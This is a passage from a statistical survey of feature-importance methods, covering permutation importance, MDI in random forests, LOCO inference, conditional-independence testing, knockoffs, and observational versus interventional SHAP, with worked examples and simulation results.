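In favourable conditions, a set of good models can recover the signal features. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports a simulation with 1,000 cases, 1,000 features and a correlation parameter of 0.9. The features that appeared most often and had the highest importance among the 1,000 best sparse models closely matched the signal features. However, the outcomes came from a logistic model with few signal features, and the method searched for models of exactly that kind.

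*CASHomon Sets* (2026) shows how a poorly matched model class can affect importance scores. It compares sets of near-optimal models drawn from several classes with sets of decision trees alone. On one task, which a neural network appeared to solve perfectly, the set of trees included some that predicted worse than a constant. Some features had negative importance in those trees, while the models in the mixed set agreed on the scores. A model is near-optimal only relative to the models it is compared with, so the analyst should check how accurate they are before interpreting the range of importance scores.

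### Extrapolation

Permutation importance goes wrong in accurate models because it also depends on predictions that accuracy does not test. Under squared error, the random error in the outcome cancels out, and the score of a fitted model is

S(f̂) = E[(f*(X) − f̂(X̃_j, X₋j))²] − E[(f*(X) − f̂(X))²]

The second term is the excess risk, which is small for an accurate model. The first term contains the model's predictions after shuffling. Many of the shuffled combinations of feature values may be unlike anything in the training data, and a model with low risk can predict almost anything for them.

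In the running example with ρ = 0.99, the difference between X1 and X2 has a standard deviation of 0.14, which rises to 1.41 after a shuffle. In about 76% of shuffled cases, the two features differ by more than they do in 99.7% of real cases.

When one feature is an exact copy of another, its permutation importance can be any positive number. In the earlier example from Ewald and colleagues, the model is x1 − x2, where X2 = X1 and the outcome is unrelated to both. The model c(x1 − x2) also predicts 0 in every real case, so no test set could distinguish between the two. But if the features have variance 1, shuffling X1 gives the model's predictions a variance of 2c². Permutation importance is therefore 2 when c = 1, as in their example, and 200 when c = 10.

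The copy doesn't have to be exact. If X2 equals X1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model x1 − x2 has an excess risk of 0.01, and X1 still has a permutation importance of 2.

The size of the problem depends on how a model extrapolates. A linear model extends its flat surface in every direction, which gives a reasonable estimate if the true function is also linear. In that case, collinearity (strong linear dependence between features) doesn't change permutation importance for given coefficients, as *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also finds. But collinearity makes the estimated coefficients less precise, which is why X2 had an average score of about 1 in samples of 100.

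Forests have no such surface to extend. Fröhlich and colleagues trained forests on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, where f* = x1 + x2. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with the noise feature X3. The forests explained 89% of the variance in new cases, close to the maximum of 91%. They explained only 45% in test data where the features kept their individual distributions but were independent of each other.

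The subtitle of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) states that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can be a refit without the feature, as in LOCO, or a model of how the feature depends on the others, which conditional permutation needs. A formula from Molnar and colleagues shows how much conditional permutation helps. For any fitted model under squared error,

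conditional permutation importance = 2E[Cov(f*(X), f̂(X) | X₋j)]

If feature j is noise, f* does not vary once the other features are known, so the covariance is zero. A noise feature therefore has a conditional permutation importance of zero in every fitted model. In the model ½x1 + ½x2, for instance, conditional permutation lowers the score of X2 from 0.495 to 0.

A conditional redraw of X2 changes the individual predictions of ½x1 + ½x2 but leaves their average loss the same. This contradicts de Marchi and colleagues' claim that replacing the values of a feature the model uses always raises the loss, and that only refitting can therefore guarantee a score of zero for an unnecessary feature.

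The guarantee applies only to noise features. A signal feature also has a conditional score of zero if the fitted model ignores it. Its score can be very small even when the model uses it, as with X1, which scores 0.02 in the same model.

The analyst also needs the right conditional distribution. If the estimated distribution is wrong, the redrawn values can again be unrealistic, and a noise feature can get a positive score. Burk and colleagues' software offers several ways to estimate the distribution, from a normal distribution to specially designed forests. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and swapping only the residuals between cases, which works if the residuals are independent of the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues propose versions of conditional permutation and knockoffs that first transform the features to a normal distribution, as well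 as a restricted form of accumulated local effects plots, which move a feature only a short way from its observed values.

### How forests compute mean decrease in impurity

MDI does not shuffle anything. It comes from the training of the forest itself. Each tree starts with all the cases in its sample at one node. The procedure picks a few features at random, tries every cut point on each of them, and splits the node at the cut that most reduces the squared error. It then does the same at the two new nodes, and so on. The reduction from a cut is

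w₋w₊(ȳ₊ − ȳ₋)²

where w₋ and w₊ are the shares of the node's cases on the two sides of the cut, and ȳ₋ and ȳ₊ are their mean outcomes. MDI multiplies each reduction by the number of cases at the node and credits it to the feature used for the split. Each tree's scores are scaled to sum to 1 and then averaged over the forest.

The formula compares average outcomes on either side of a cut without holding the other features fixed, so a feature's score at a node reflects its marginal association with the outcome among the cases there. In the running example with ρ = 0.9, the best first cut on X1 reduces the squared error by 0.64, and the best on X2 by 0.52. If the random selection at that node includes X2 but not X1, the tree splits on X2, and the 0.52 counts toward the importance of the noise feature X2.

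Giving every split access to all the features would correct that mistake, but some noise features score higher than signal features even in a direct comparison. Fröhlich and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of five normal features with variance 1, where Y = X1 + X2 + error and the error also had variance 1. They fitted forests under three correlation patterns and averaged the MDI scores over 1,000 runs. The features were independent in the first pattern, and every pair had a correlation of 0.8 in the second. The third was the same as the second, except that the correlation between X1 and X2 was 0.5. The signal features, X1 and X2, had the highest scores in the first two patterns, but the three noise features had the highest scores in the third.

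The features' covariances with the outcome Y explain this. In the third pattern, X1 has a covariance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with Y, while each noise feature has 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The noise features have the higher covariance because each is a better proxy for both signal features than the signal features are for each other. For normal features, the best first cut reduces the squared error by 2/π times the squared covariance.

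| Correlations | First cut on a signal feature | First cut on a noise feature | Highest average MDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.64 | 0 | signal |
| All 0.8 | 2.06 | 1.63 | signal |
| 0.5 between X1 and X2, otherwise 0.8 | 1.43 | 1.63 | noise |

In all three patterns, the regression function is x1 + x2, and its permutation importance is 2 for each signal feature and 0 for each noise feature.

More data may not help. In the simulation with 100 features, Fröhlich and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well MDI separated signal from noise. The area is 1 if every signal feature ranks above every noise feature. It was 0.417 with both 500 and 5,000 cases, although the forests predicted better with 5,000. The area is 0.417 when one noise feature ranks first and the two signal features rank second and third, so X3 probably ranked first in nearly every run.

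MDI also counts overfitting as importance, because it measures the reduction in error on the same cases used to choose the splits. Suppose the outcome is pure chance and a tree grows until every leaf contains a single case. The squared error on the training data falls to zero, so the whole variance of the outcome is attributed to the splits. The scaled scores still sum to 1, even though no feature predicts anything. In a real problem, the scores from deep trees similarly include the random part of the outcome, spread among the features.

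Trees tend to give more of this credit to continuous features and to categorical features with many values. A binary feature can be split in only one way, while a continuous feature with 100 distinct values can be split in 99, and the tree keeps the best split. By luck alone, the best of 99 splits usually reduces the training error more than a single split does. A random patient number could therefore outrank a binary gene variant with a weak real effect.

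Shallower trees, larger leaves and computing permutation importance on cases the model has not seen all limit this problem. Molnar and colleagues consider unseen cases necessary for an unbiased estimate of the loss. Fisher and colleagues prove that training cases can suffice if the class of models is simple enough for the sample size. Fully grown trees do not meet this condition because they can fit any outcomes. Using unseen cases does not correct for correlation, which distorted MDI scores even in forests that predicted well.

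### Local sample weighting

Fröhlich and colleagues change how the forest chooses its splits. Before considering a cut on feature j, they give each case the weight

w(x) = P(X_j = x_j) / P(X_j = x_j | X₋j = x₋j)

The method gives large weights to cases whose value of feature j is unusual given their other features. In the weighted data, feature j keeps its distribution but is independent of the other features. This is a form of inverse probability weighting, which researchers in causal inference use to make treated and untreated patients comparable.

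In the earlier example, two balanced binary features agree in 80% of cases and f* = x1. When X2 is assessed, cases where the features agree get the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and cases where they differ get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each of the four combinations then carries a quarter of the total weight. The average outcome is now 0.5 at both values of X2, instead of 0.2 and 0.8, so splitting on X2 gains nothing.

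However, the weights make a few cases count for much more than the others. The Kish formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. In this example, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 640. If the features agreed in 99% of cases, it would be only 40. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the weights have infinite variance, so a handful of cases can dominate even a large sample.

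Fröhlich and colleagues therefore let the analyst set a minimum effective sample size and trim the largest weights until the sample reaches it. Lowering the minimum removes more of the correlation but makes the predictions less stable. In their simulations, they set the minimum to a quarter of the cases at each node. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for two of their seven regression functions, with 100 features and little random error.

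| f* | Features | Cases | Ordinary forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| x1 + x2 | continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| x1 + x2 | three values | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| x1 + x2 | three values | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| 1 if x1 and x2 are both at least 0, otherwise 0 | continuous | 500 | 0.629 | 0.959 |
| 1 if x1 and x2 are both at least 0, otherwise 0 | continuous | 5,000 | 0.881 | 1.000 |

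Weighting lowered the share of variance explained on ordinary test data only slightly, by at most 0.018. When the signal features belonged to separate groups of correlated features, ordinary forests already ranked them almost perfectly, and weighting made little difference. The results were weakest for x1 + x2. For this function, weighting brought no improvement with 500 cases and three-valued features, and the ranking was still far from perfect with 5,000 cases and continuous features. Weighting cannot help with XOR, because its inputs are already independent and all the weights equal 1.

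### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, change the quantity being estimated rather than how the model is trained. Their decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would have if feature j were independent of the other features while f* and the distribution of feature j stayed the same. In the running example, decorrelated LOCO is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2 at every correlation below 1, whereas ordinary LOCO for X1 falls to about 0.02 at ρ = 0.99.

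Correlation no longer affects the quantity, but it still makes the estimate less precise. Verdinelli and Wasserman compare this to linear regression, where correlation widens a coefficient's confidence interval without changing its true value. At ρ = 0.99, 1,000 cases determine the coefficient of X1 about as precisely as 20 cases with uncorrelated features. If another feature is an exact copy of X1, the interval is infinitely long, which fits their view that importance is then not identified.

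Estimating decorrelated LOCO without assumptions about f* also reintroduces extrapolation, because the calculation requires f* at combinations of features that are rare in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore tried simpler models too. In one, the outcome is the sum of a linear term in the feature of interest (or in a few chosen functions of it), linear terms in its products with the other features, and any function of those other features. They simulated data sets of 10,000 cases and counted how often the confidence intervals contained the true value. They used additive models or forests for the preliminary regressions that each method needed.

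| Mean outcome | No assumptions, additive | No assumptions, forest | Interaction model, additive | Interaction model, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x³ | 79% | 75% | 97% | 30% |
| 2x1x2 | 88% | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| x²(x + 7/5) + (25/9)z² | 20% | 21% | 98% | 85% |
| 2x² + xz | 83% | 5% | 85% | 100% |

They concluded that no method did well in every case, though the interaction model was usually best. They attributed the poor results of the assumption-free version mainly to extrapolation. Extrapolation can't be the whole explanation, because that version covered the true value only about a fifth of the time in the third row, where x and z are independent and every combination of their values is equally common.

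Verdinelli and Wasserman also outline a version of LOCO computed on weighted data. Its ideal weights are the same as those in local sample weighting, but they would choose the weights by a different method and apply them to the whole sample at once. When features are strongly correlated, both methods therefore get nearly all their information from the few unusual cases that separate the features, and anything more has to come from assumptions about the shape of f*.

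Whether to remove the correlation depends on the question. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) compared several scores in simulations with correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, and reported that most versions of LOCO, but not decorrelated LOCO, underestimated the importance of correlated features. The word "underestimated" is correct only if importance should not depend on correlation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this assumption is a subjective choice about what importance should capture. For the clinic that wants to drop one of its two tests, the ordinary LOCO of 0.02 is the right score.

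## Estimating a feature's importance in the population

An analyst can estimate a feature's population importance from a sample and attach a margin of error. The best-developed theory for doing this concerns the target of LOCO, which is the rise in optimal risk when the analyst withholds a feature. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) define this target for single features and groups of features in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. They also allow other measures of performance, such as the share of correct classifications. For each standard measure they discuss, the best predictor is f* or a simple transformation of it, so the analyst can use any learning procedure that estimates f* well.

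### From a sample to an interval

The procedure they recommend for flexible models is called cross-fitting. Under squared error it has five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside. Fit a model with all the features to the other four parts, and a second model without feature j.
3. For each case in the part set aside, compute the loss difference d = (Y − f̂₋j(X₋j))² − (Y − f̂(X))².
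4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other parts.
5. Average d over all n cases to estimate the importance. The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

In the running example, Y = X1 + error, suppose ρ = 0.9 and the error is standard normal. The population importance of X1 is then 0.19. With 1,000 cases and nearly perfect models, d has a standard deviation of about 0.91, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.029. A typical interval therefore runs from 0.13 to 0.25.

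Real models are not perfect, and their errors shift the centre of the interval. Zhao and Williamson give the size of the shift under squared error. Writing f*₋j for the best predictor without feature j, they show that

importance in the fitted models − population importance = E[(f̂₋j − f*₋j)²] − E[(f̂ − f*)²]

If the excess risk is 0.05 for the model without X1 and 0.01 for the full model, the estimate centres on 0.23 instead of the true value of 0.19. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value in only about 70% of samples.

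The shift depends on squared errors, so the models do not have to be very accurate. If the typical distance between each model and its target shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the shift shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of the standard error, and becomes negligible by comparison in large samples. Many flexible procedures can achieve this if the regression function is smooth enough or has a simple structure, but the analyst cannot confirm that a procedure has done so without knowing f*.

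Zhao and Williamson also study a method that fits many small models, each to a random subset of cases and features. It compares the average prediction of all these models with the average of those fitted without feature j. Its intervals describe the fitted ensemble, but they are also valid for the population if both averages approach the best predictors fast enough. In simulations, this method and Williamson and colleagues' method agreed most closely when the learning procedure suited the data.

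Estimating importance on held-out data matters as much as having an accurate model. Williamson and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes between 100 and 4,000 cases. For random forests and for a weighted combination of several learners, the coverage of the confidence intervals approached 95% as the sample grew only with cross-fitting, which fits the model on one part of the data and evaluates it on another. A correctly specified parametric model worked with or without cross-fitting, because it was too simple to overfit much.

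### Why zero is the hard case

These intervals are valid only if the importance is positive. For X2 in the running example, the best predictor is the same function with or without the feature. If the analyst had that function, d would be 0 for every case and its average would not vary between samples. With fitted models, the average is only the difference between two small fitting errors, and the distribution of that difference depends on the learning procedure.

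The error in an estimate of a feature's population importance often behaves differently when the true importance is zero. The same happens when the square of a population mean μ is estimated by squaring the average of 10,000 observations with variance 1. The average has a standard error of 0.01. If μ = 1, the squared average is approximately normal with a standard error of 0.02. If μ = 0, it follows a scaled chi-squared distribution and is typically around 0.0001. Population importance is also a quadratic quantity (in a linear model it is proportional to the squared coefficient), and Verdinelli and Wasserman describe the same change in such quantities. When the true value is not zero, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) and is approximately normal, while at zero it often shrinks like 1/n and follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions.

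The problem is worse with flexible models, because their fitting errors usually shrink more slowly than 1/n and have no standard distribution. According to Williamson and colleagues, if a test doesn't account for this, it may reject the hypothesis of zero importance too often or almost never when that hypothesis is true, depending on how the analyst fits the two models.

Small positive importance is also a problem, because the estimate's behaviour changes gradually as importance moves away from zero. An ideal confidence interval would have correct coverage at every level of importance, with a length of order n^(−1/2) for important features and 1/n for unimportant ones. Verdinelli and Wasserman knew of no such interval, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* still described the problem as unsolved in 2025.

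### Splitting the sample and its cost

Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the two risks from different cases. They evaluate the full model on half the sample and the model without feature j on the other half. Each estimated risk varies from sample to sample even if the feature is noise, so the difference between the two has an ordinary standard error. In their simulations, the resulting test kept its false-positive rate at 5% with cross-fitting, but not without it.

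Using separate cases for the two models makes the estimate less precise. When both models predict the same case, its random error enters both losses and mostly cancels in d, but this cancellation is lost with separate cases. For X1 in the example with 1,000 cases, the standard error rises from 0.029 to 0.098, and the analyst would need nearly twelve times as many cases to make up for it. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect X1 in only about 61% of samples, even with perfect models.

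For the noise feature X2, the standard error is 0.089, so a typical two-sided 95% interval extends to about 0.18, nearly the true importance of X1. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01 would take about 300,000 cases.

With a large enough sample, a test of exactly zero importance will reject even for features that hardly matter. The analyst can instead choose a threshold β and test whether the importance exceeds it. The analyst must still split the data, because the null hypothesis still includes zero importance.

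In an application to HIV, Williamson and colleagues analysed 611 viruses to find which parts of the viral protein predict resistance to an antibody. They tested 13 groups of features, and five had p-values below 0.00001. Each test compared a model using only geographic region with a model using region and one of the groups, so these p-values do not show that any group adds information beyond what the others provide. For example, two of the five groups were the antibody's binding footprint and the sites that vary with it, which probably carry much of the same information about resistance.

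Verdinelli and Wasserman instead widen the interval by an amount of order n^(−1/2). They point out that splitting has essentially the same effect, since it also protects coverage by giving up precision at zero. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs a confidence set that includes zero exactly when a separate test of no importance fails to reject. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) avoids the loss of power when the analyst knows the distribution from which the features' values were drawn, as in an experiment. To test whether a feature has no effect on anyone's outcome, the analyst redraws its values from that distribution, leaves the outcomes unchanged, and sees how unusual the real data are in comparison. This test is exact in finite samples, but it also requires the features to be independent.

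### The Shah–Peters theorem

All these methods rely on assumptions about either the accuracy of the models or the distribution of the features. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a test of whether Y is independent of X_j given X₋j, where the features in X₋j are continuous, wrongly rejects with probability at most 5% under every continuous distribution for which conditional independence holds. Then it also rejects with probability at most 5% under every continuous distribution for which conditional independence fails, so it is no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The result holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

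The proof works by encoding one feature in the distant digits of another. Suppose Y depends on X_j, and a case has X_j = 0.83 and another feature Z = 0.417265. Replacing Z with 0.41726583 appends the digits of X_j. The new value is almost identical to the old one, but X_j can be read from it, so X_j adds no information about Y once the new Z is known. Doing this for every case produces data that satisfy conditional independence and are as close as we like to the original data. A test that often rejects for the original data will therefore also wrongly reject for some version of the modified data.

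Tests fail because there are many ways to hide the digits, and no test can guard against all of them at once. This can happen even when no conditionally independent distribution is close to the dependent one. Shah and Peters show that, with bounded variables, some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event.

The theorem fails if X₋j takes only a few values, because the analyst can then group the cases that share a value and test independence by shuffling X_j within each group. With continuous features, hardly any two cases share the same X₋j, so there are almost no groups to shuffle within.

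The theorem also applies to tests of whether a feature is signal or noise. If X_j is conditionally independent of the outcome, it is a noise feature, so a test that is valid whenever X_j is noise is also valid under conditional independence. By the theorem, such a test has no power to detect any signal feature.

The risk of a fitted model, which held-out data can estimate, is an upper limit on the optimal risk, but no test set can rule out a better predictor. An analyst who concludes that X_j is important must therefore assume that no function of the other features predicts much better than the model fitted without X_j. Concluding that X_j is unimportant requires the corresponding assumption about the full model, that no function of all the features predicts much better than it does. The interval theory makes both assumptions through its rate condition.

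Failure to reject therefore does not show that a feature is noise. Even with good assumptions, an analyst can establish only that the feature's importance is below some limit. *Computationally Efficient Feature Significance and Importance for Machine Learning Models* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) includes an example in which a test often misses signal features. The outcome was 2 + X1 + X2 + error, with a correlation of 0.85 between the features and an error variance of 10. A LOCO test with 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases found each feature insignificant about half the time.

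Milder versions of the hidden-digits example occur in practice. If one clinic rounds weights to the nearest half kilogram and another to the nearest tenth, the last digit of a patient's weight carries information about the clinic. A scientist can reasonably assume that the outcome does not change sharply with that last digit. Shah and Peters conclude that this kind of domain knowledge must guide the choice of test.

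### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test that turns the necessary assumption into one about prediction. The analyst predicts X_j from the other features, predicts Y from the other features, and multiplies the two residuals for each case to get R. The test statistic, the generalised covariance measure, is

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If X_j is conditionally independent of the outcome and both predictions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal. Each model needs only moderate accuracy, because the error in the mean of R includes the product of the two models' errors. It is enough for both mean squared errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), and one may shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate.

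This can still be demanding. With ten other features and no simpler structure to exploit, at least one of the two regression functions would need to have about five derivatives.

In the running example, the residuals for X1 are X1 − 0.9X2 and Y − 0.9X2, and their product has mean 0.19. With 1,000 cases, T would be around 12, while the sample-splitting test statistic would be about 2. For X2, the product has mean zero but a standard deviation of 0.44, so T still has an ordinary distribution in this case, where the LOCO estimate breaks down.

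The test can detect only features whose conditional covariance with the outcome, averaged over the other features, is nonzero. In XOR, this covariance is 0.25 when the other input is 0 and −0.25 when it is 1, so the average is zero and the test misses both signal features. It also misses X when X is standard normal and Y = X² + error. The analyst can add transformed features, such as X² or products of X_j with other features, and use the largest of the resulting statistics, but must not use the data from the test to choose the transformations.

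Testing the residuals for full independence would detect more, but it could also reject conditional independence when it holds. Shah and Peters give the example X = Z·N1 and Y = Z·N2, where Z, N1 and N2 are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but their residuals both tend to be large in magnitude when Z is far from zero, so the residuals are dependent even though their covariance is zero. A non-zero average covariance is also more specific evidence, because it is possible only if f* varies with the feature. A feature that changes only the spread of the outcome does not produce one.

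### Knockoffs

The model-X approach in *Panning for Gold* assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features, but it requires the analyst to know the features' joint distribution. The analyst then knows what the other features reveal about X_j, which rules out the hidden digits.

For each feature, the analyst generates an artificial knockoff without using the outcome. Swapping a feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. The analyst then fits a model to the features and knockoffs together and subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of its original. If a feature is independent of the outcome given the other features, it is statistically interchangeable with its knockoff, so the difference is as likely to be negative as positive.

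The negative differences therefore indicate how many of the positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 25 features have differences above a threshold t and one has a difference below −t. The estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/25 = 8%, where the added 1 is a safety margin. The analyst picks the lowest threshold that keeps this share under a chosen limit, such as 10%. The procedure guarantees that the average share of false discoveries over repeated samples stays within the limit, even if the model predicts badly. The guarantee does not establish that any particular selected feature is signal, and it does not cover the features left out.

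Correlation reduces the power of knockoffs too. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.99 and the analyst makes both knockoffs equally correlated with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.98, so each knockoff is hard to distinguish from its original. Horel and Giesecke add that including knockoffs in training can change the model's predictions.

In some experiments, the researcher chose the feature distribution and therefore knows it. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that estimating it is often easier than modelling the outcome, for example when a single measuring device produces all the features, or when many cases have recorded features but no outcome.

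### Conditional permutation and Shapley importance

Conditional permutation has an advantage over LOCO when the feature is noise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that conditional permutation's estimate of the feature's importance approaches zero if either the fitted model learns to ignore the feature or the analyst redraws the feature from the right distribution, a property they call double robustness. LOCO's estimate approaches zero only if the errors of two separately fitted models cancel.

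The running example shows how this works. Let the fitted model be b1x1 + b2x2. Suppose the analyst predicts X2 as cX1 instead of ρX1, and shuffles the residuals between cases. The score of the noise feature X2 is then

2b2(ρ − c)(1 − b1 − b2c)

This is zero if the model ignores X2 (b2 = 0) or if X2 is redrawn correctly (c = ρ), and it is small if both are nearly true. Setting c = 0 gives plain permutation, which loses the second protection. The first protection offers limited reassurance, because the analyst is trying to find out whether the model should ignore X2.

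When a feature's true importance is zero, double robustness makes the estimate approach zero but does not provide a standard error. The leading variance term vanishes for conditional permutation importance, as it does for LOCO, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues correct the estimated variance to obtain a valid test. They knew of no fully valid test for plain permutation importance, and they cite simulations in which an ordinary t-test rejected too often when features were highly correlated.

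Intervals for Shapley importance have taken longer to develop. Burk and colleagues left them out of their software because the coverage of the existing ones was unclear. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) derives intervals for the version that accounts for dependence between features. In the main simulation, with 500 cases and 100 repetitions, 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. The test was favourable because the five features were independent and the prediction function was known and linear.

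Gnasso's intervals describe how a prediction function's output varies with the features, and their calculation does not use the outcome. They therefore describe the population only as far as the function is close to f*. They also have no theoretical guarantee when a feature's importance is zero. The test's error rate for the two noise features still stayed close to the nominal 5%, probably because the method estimates its averages from random draws, which add variation where there would otherwise be none.

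### Six learners on known functions

The theory does not show how well current learning procedures recover population importance from samples of ordinary size. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested this in November 2026 with simulated data for which they could calculate the true importance exactly. They compared six learners:

- two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which are pretrained networks that take the labelled cases as context and predict new ones without any further training
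- three versions of boosted trees, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost
- the elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to zero

The 48 scenarios combined two sample sizes (200 and 1,000), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four types of regression function. Each scenario had 50 runs. All features were normally distributed, and f* accounted for 80% of the variance of the outcome. Some signal features had a proxy, and others belonged to a redundant pair that entered f* through its average. The remaining 60% of the features were unrelated to everything else.

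They estimated standalone value by fitting a model to one feature at a time, the rise in optimal risk with LOCO, and Shapley importance with SAGE using the true feature distribution. They selected exactly as many top-scoring features as there were signal features, so the F1 score is the share of selected features that are signal. The table gives the averages for LOCO. Its last column shows each learner's excess risk for products as a share of the outcome's variance.

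| Learner | Linear | Threshold | Nonlinear | Products | Excess risk, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| LightGBM | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CatBoost | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The elastic net was the best learner for linear functions but useless for products, where it gave every feature an importance of exactly zero in 262 of the 600 runs. On the products, choosing features at random would have given an average F1 of about 0.35, and predicting the mean for every case would have given an excess risk of 0.80. The elastic net also did badly on the nonlinear functions, which included squares and absolute values that a linear model misses.

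Models that predicted better did not always recover the signal features better. The foundation models had much lower excess risk than the boosted trees for products, but their F1 scores were about the same. In the scenario with products, 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, TabPFN-3 scored 0.67 and TabICLv2 0.57, while the boosted trees averaged 0.75. Ten of the 15 signal features in that scenario belong to redundant pairs. Removing any one of these ten features raises the optimal risk by less than 1% of the outcome's variance, so even a small fitting error can change which features are selected.

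The foundation models estimated the relative sizes of the LOCO scores more accurately than every boosted-tree learner did, for all four types of function. For Shapley importance, which the study tested only with 10 features, the foundation models and boosted trees performed about equally well.

The foundation models and the boosted trees differed most on standalone value. For nonlinear functions, the foundation models had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for the boosted trees. For products, every feature has a standalone value of zero, but the absolute values of the estimates added up to 0.07 and 0.32 times the outcome's variance for the foundation models and 1.7 to 6.5 times for the boosted trees.

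Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that their tuning may explain part of this gap. They tuned each boosted-tree learner once, on all the features, by trying ten random configurations, and kept the same settings and number of trees for every smaller model. Settings that suit 50 features can make a model with one feature overfit badly. The problem should be milder for LOCO, which removes only one feature, but they do not rule it out. They also halved the size of the TabPFN-3 ensemble to save computing time. They describe the results as a comparison of particular protocols, not of the best each type of model can do.

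## Explaining the model and explaining the data

The scores so far describe a feature's importance across a whole population. Analysts also want to explain single predictions, such as why a bank's model gave one loan applicant a high risk of default. The most popular tool is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP takes the difference between one case's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share, called its Shapley value, is calculated with the same averaging rule as Shapley importance, but using the expected prediction for that case instead of predictive value.

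### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

A model needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to decide what to put in place of the features that are not yet known. Let S be the set of known features. The two main versions of the expected prediction are

observational: v(S) = E[f̂(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f̂(x_S, X_R)], with the remaining features X_R drawn from their own joint distribution

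The observational version draws the absent features from cases with similar values for the known features. The interventional version draws them from the whole population. The two versions give the same result if the features are independent. Many papers call them conditional and marginal, or on-manifold and off-manifold.

In the running example with ρ = 0.9, suppose the fitted model is f̂ = x1, the same as f*. The average prediction is 0. Under the interventional version, learning X2 never changes the expected prediction, so X1 gets a score of x1 and X2 gets 0.

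Under the observational version, each feature's contribution depends on which one becomes known first. If X1 becomes known first, the expected prediction moves from 0 to x1, and X2 adds nothing. If X2 becomes known first, the expected prediction moves from 0 to 0.9x2, the mean of X1 given X2 = x2, and X1 adds the remaining x1 − 0.9x2. Averaging the two orders gives x1 − 0.45x2 for X1 and 0.45x2 for X2.

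| Case (x1, x2) | Prediction | Interventional, X1 | Interventional, X2 | Observational, X1 | Observational, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.225 | 0.225 |

X2 gets almost half the credit in the first case, although the model never uses it. In the second case the prediction is exactly average, but the observational version still gives the two features equal and opposite values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the corresponding formulas for any linear model with two features.

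### The argument for the interventional version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but computed the interventional one as an approximation, because it is much easier. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. The analyst wants to know why the model produced this output.
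2. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the world. A computer will accept any value of x1 together with any value of x2.
3. To find the effect of some inputs, we set them and leave the others alone. The others then keep their own distribution, which gives the interventional version.
4. An input that the model never uses has no effect on the output, so it should get zero.

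Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the fourth step into an axiom. They call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features, and the dummy axiom requires every dummy to get zero. X2 is a dummy in f̂ = x1, so the observational version violates the axiom. Seven of the ten features were also dummies in a linear model they fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients, but the observational version gave them non-zero values.

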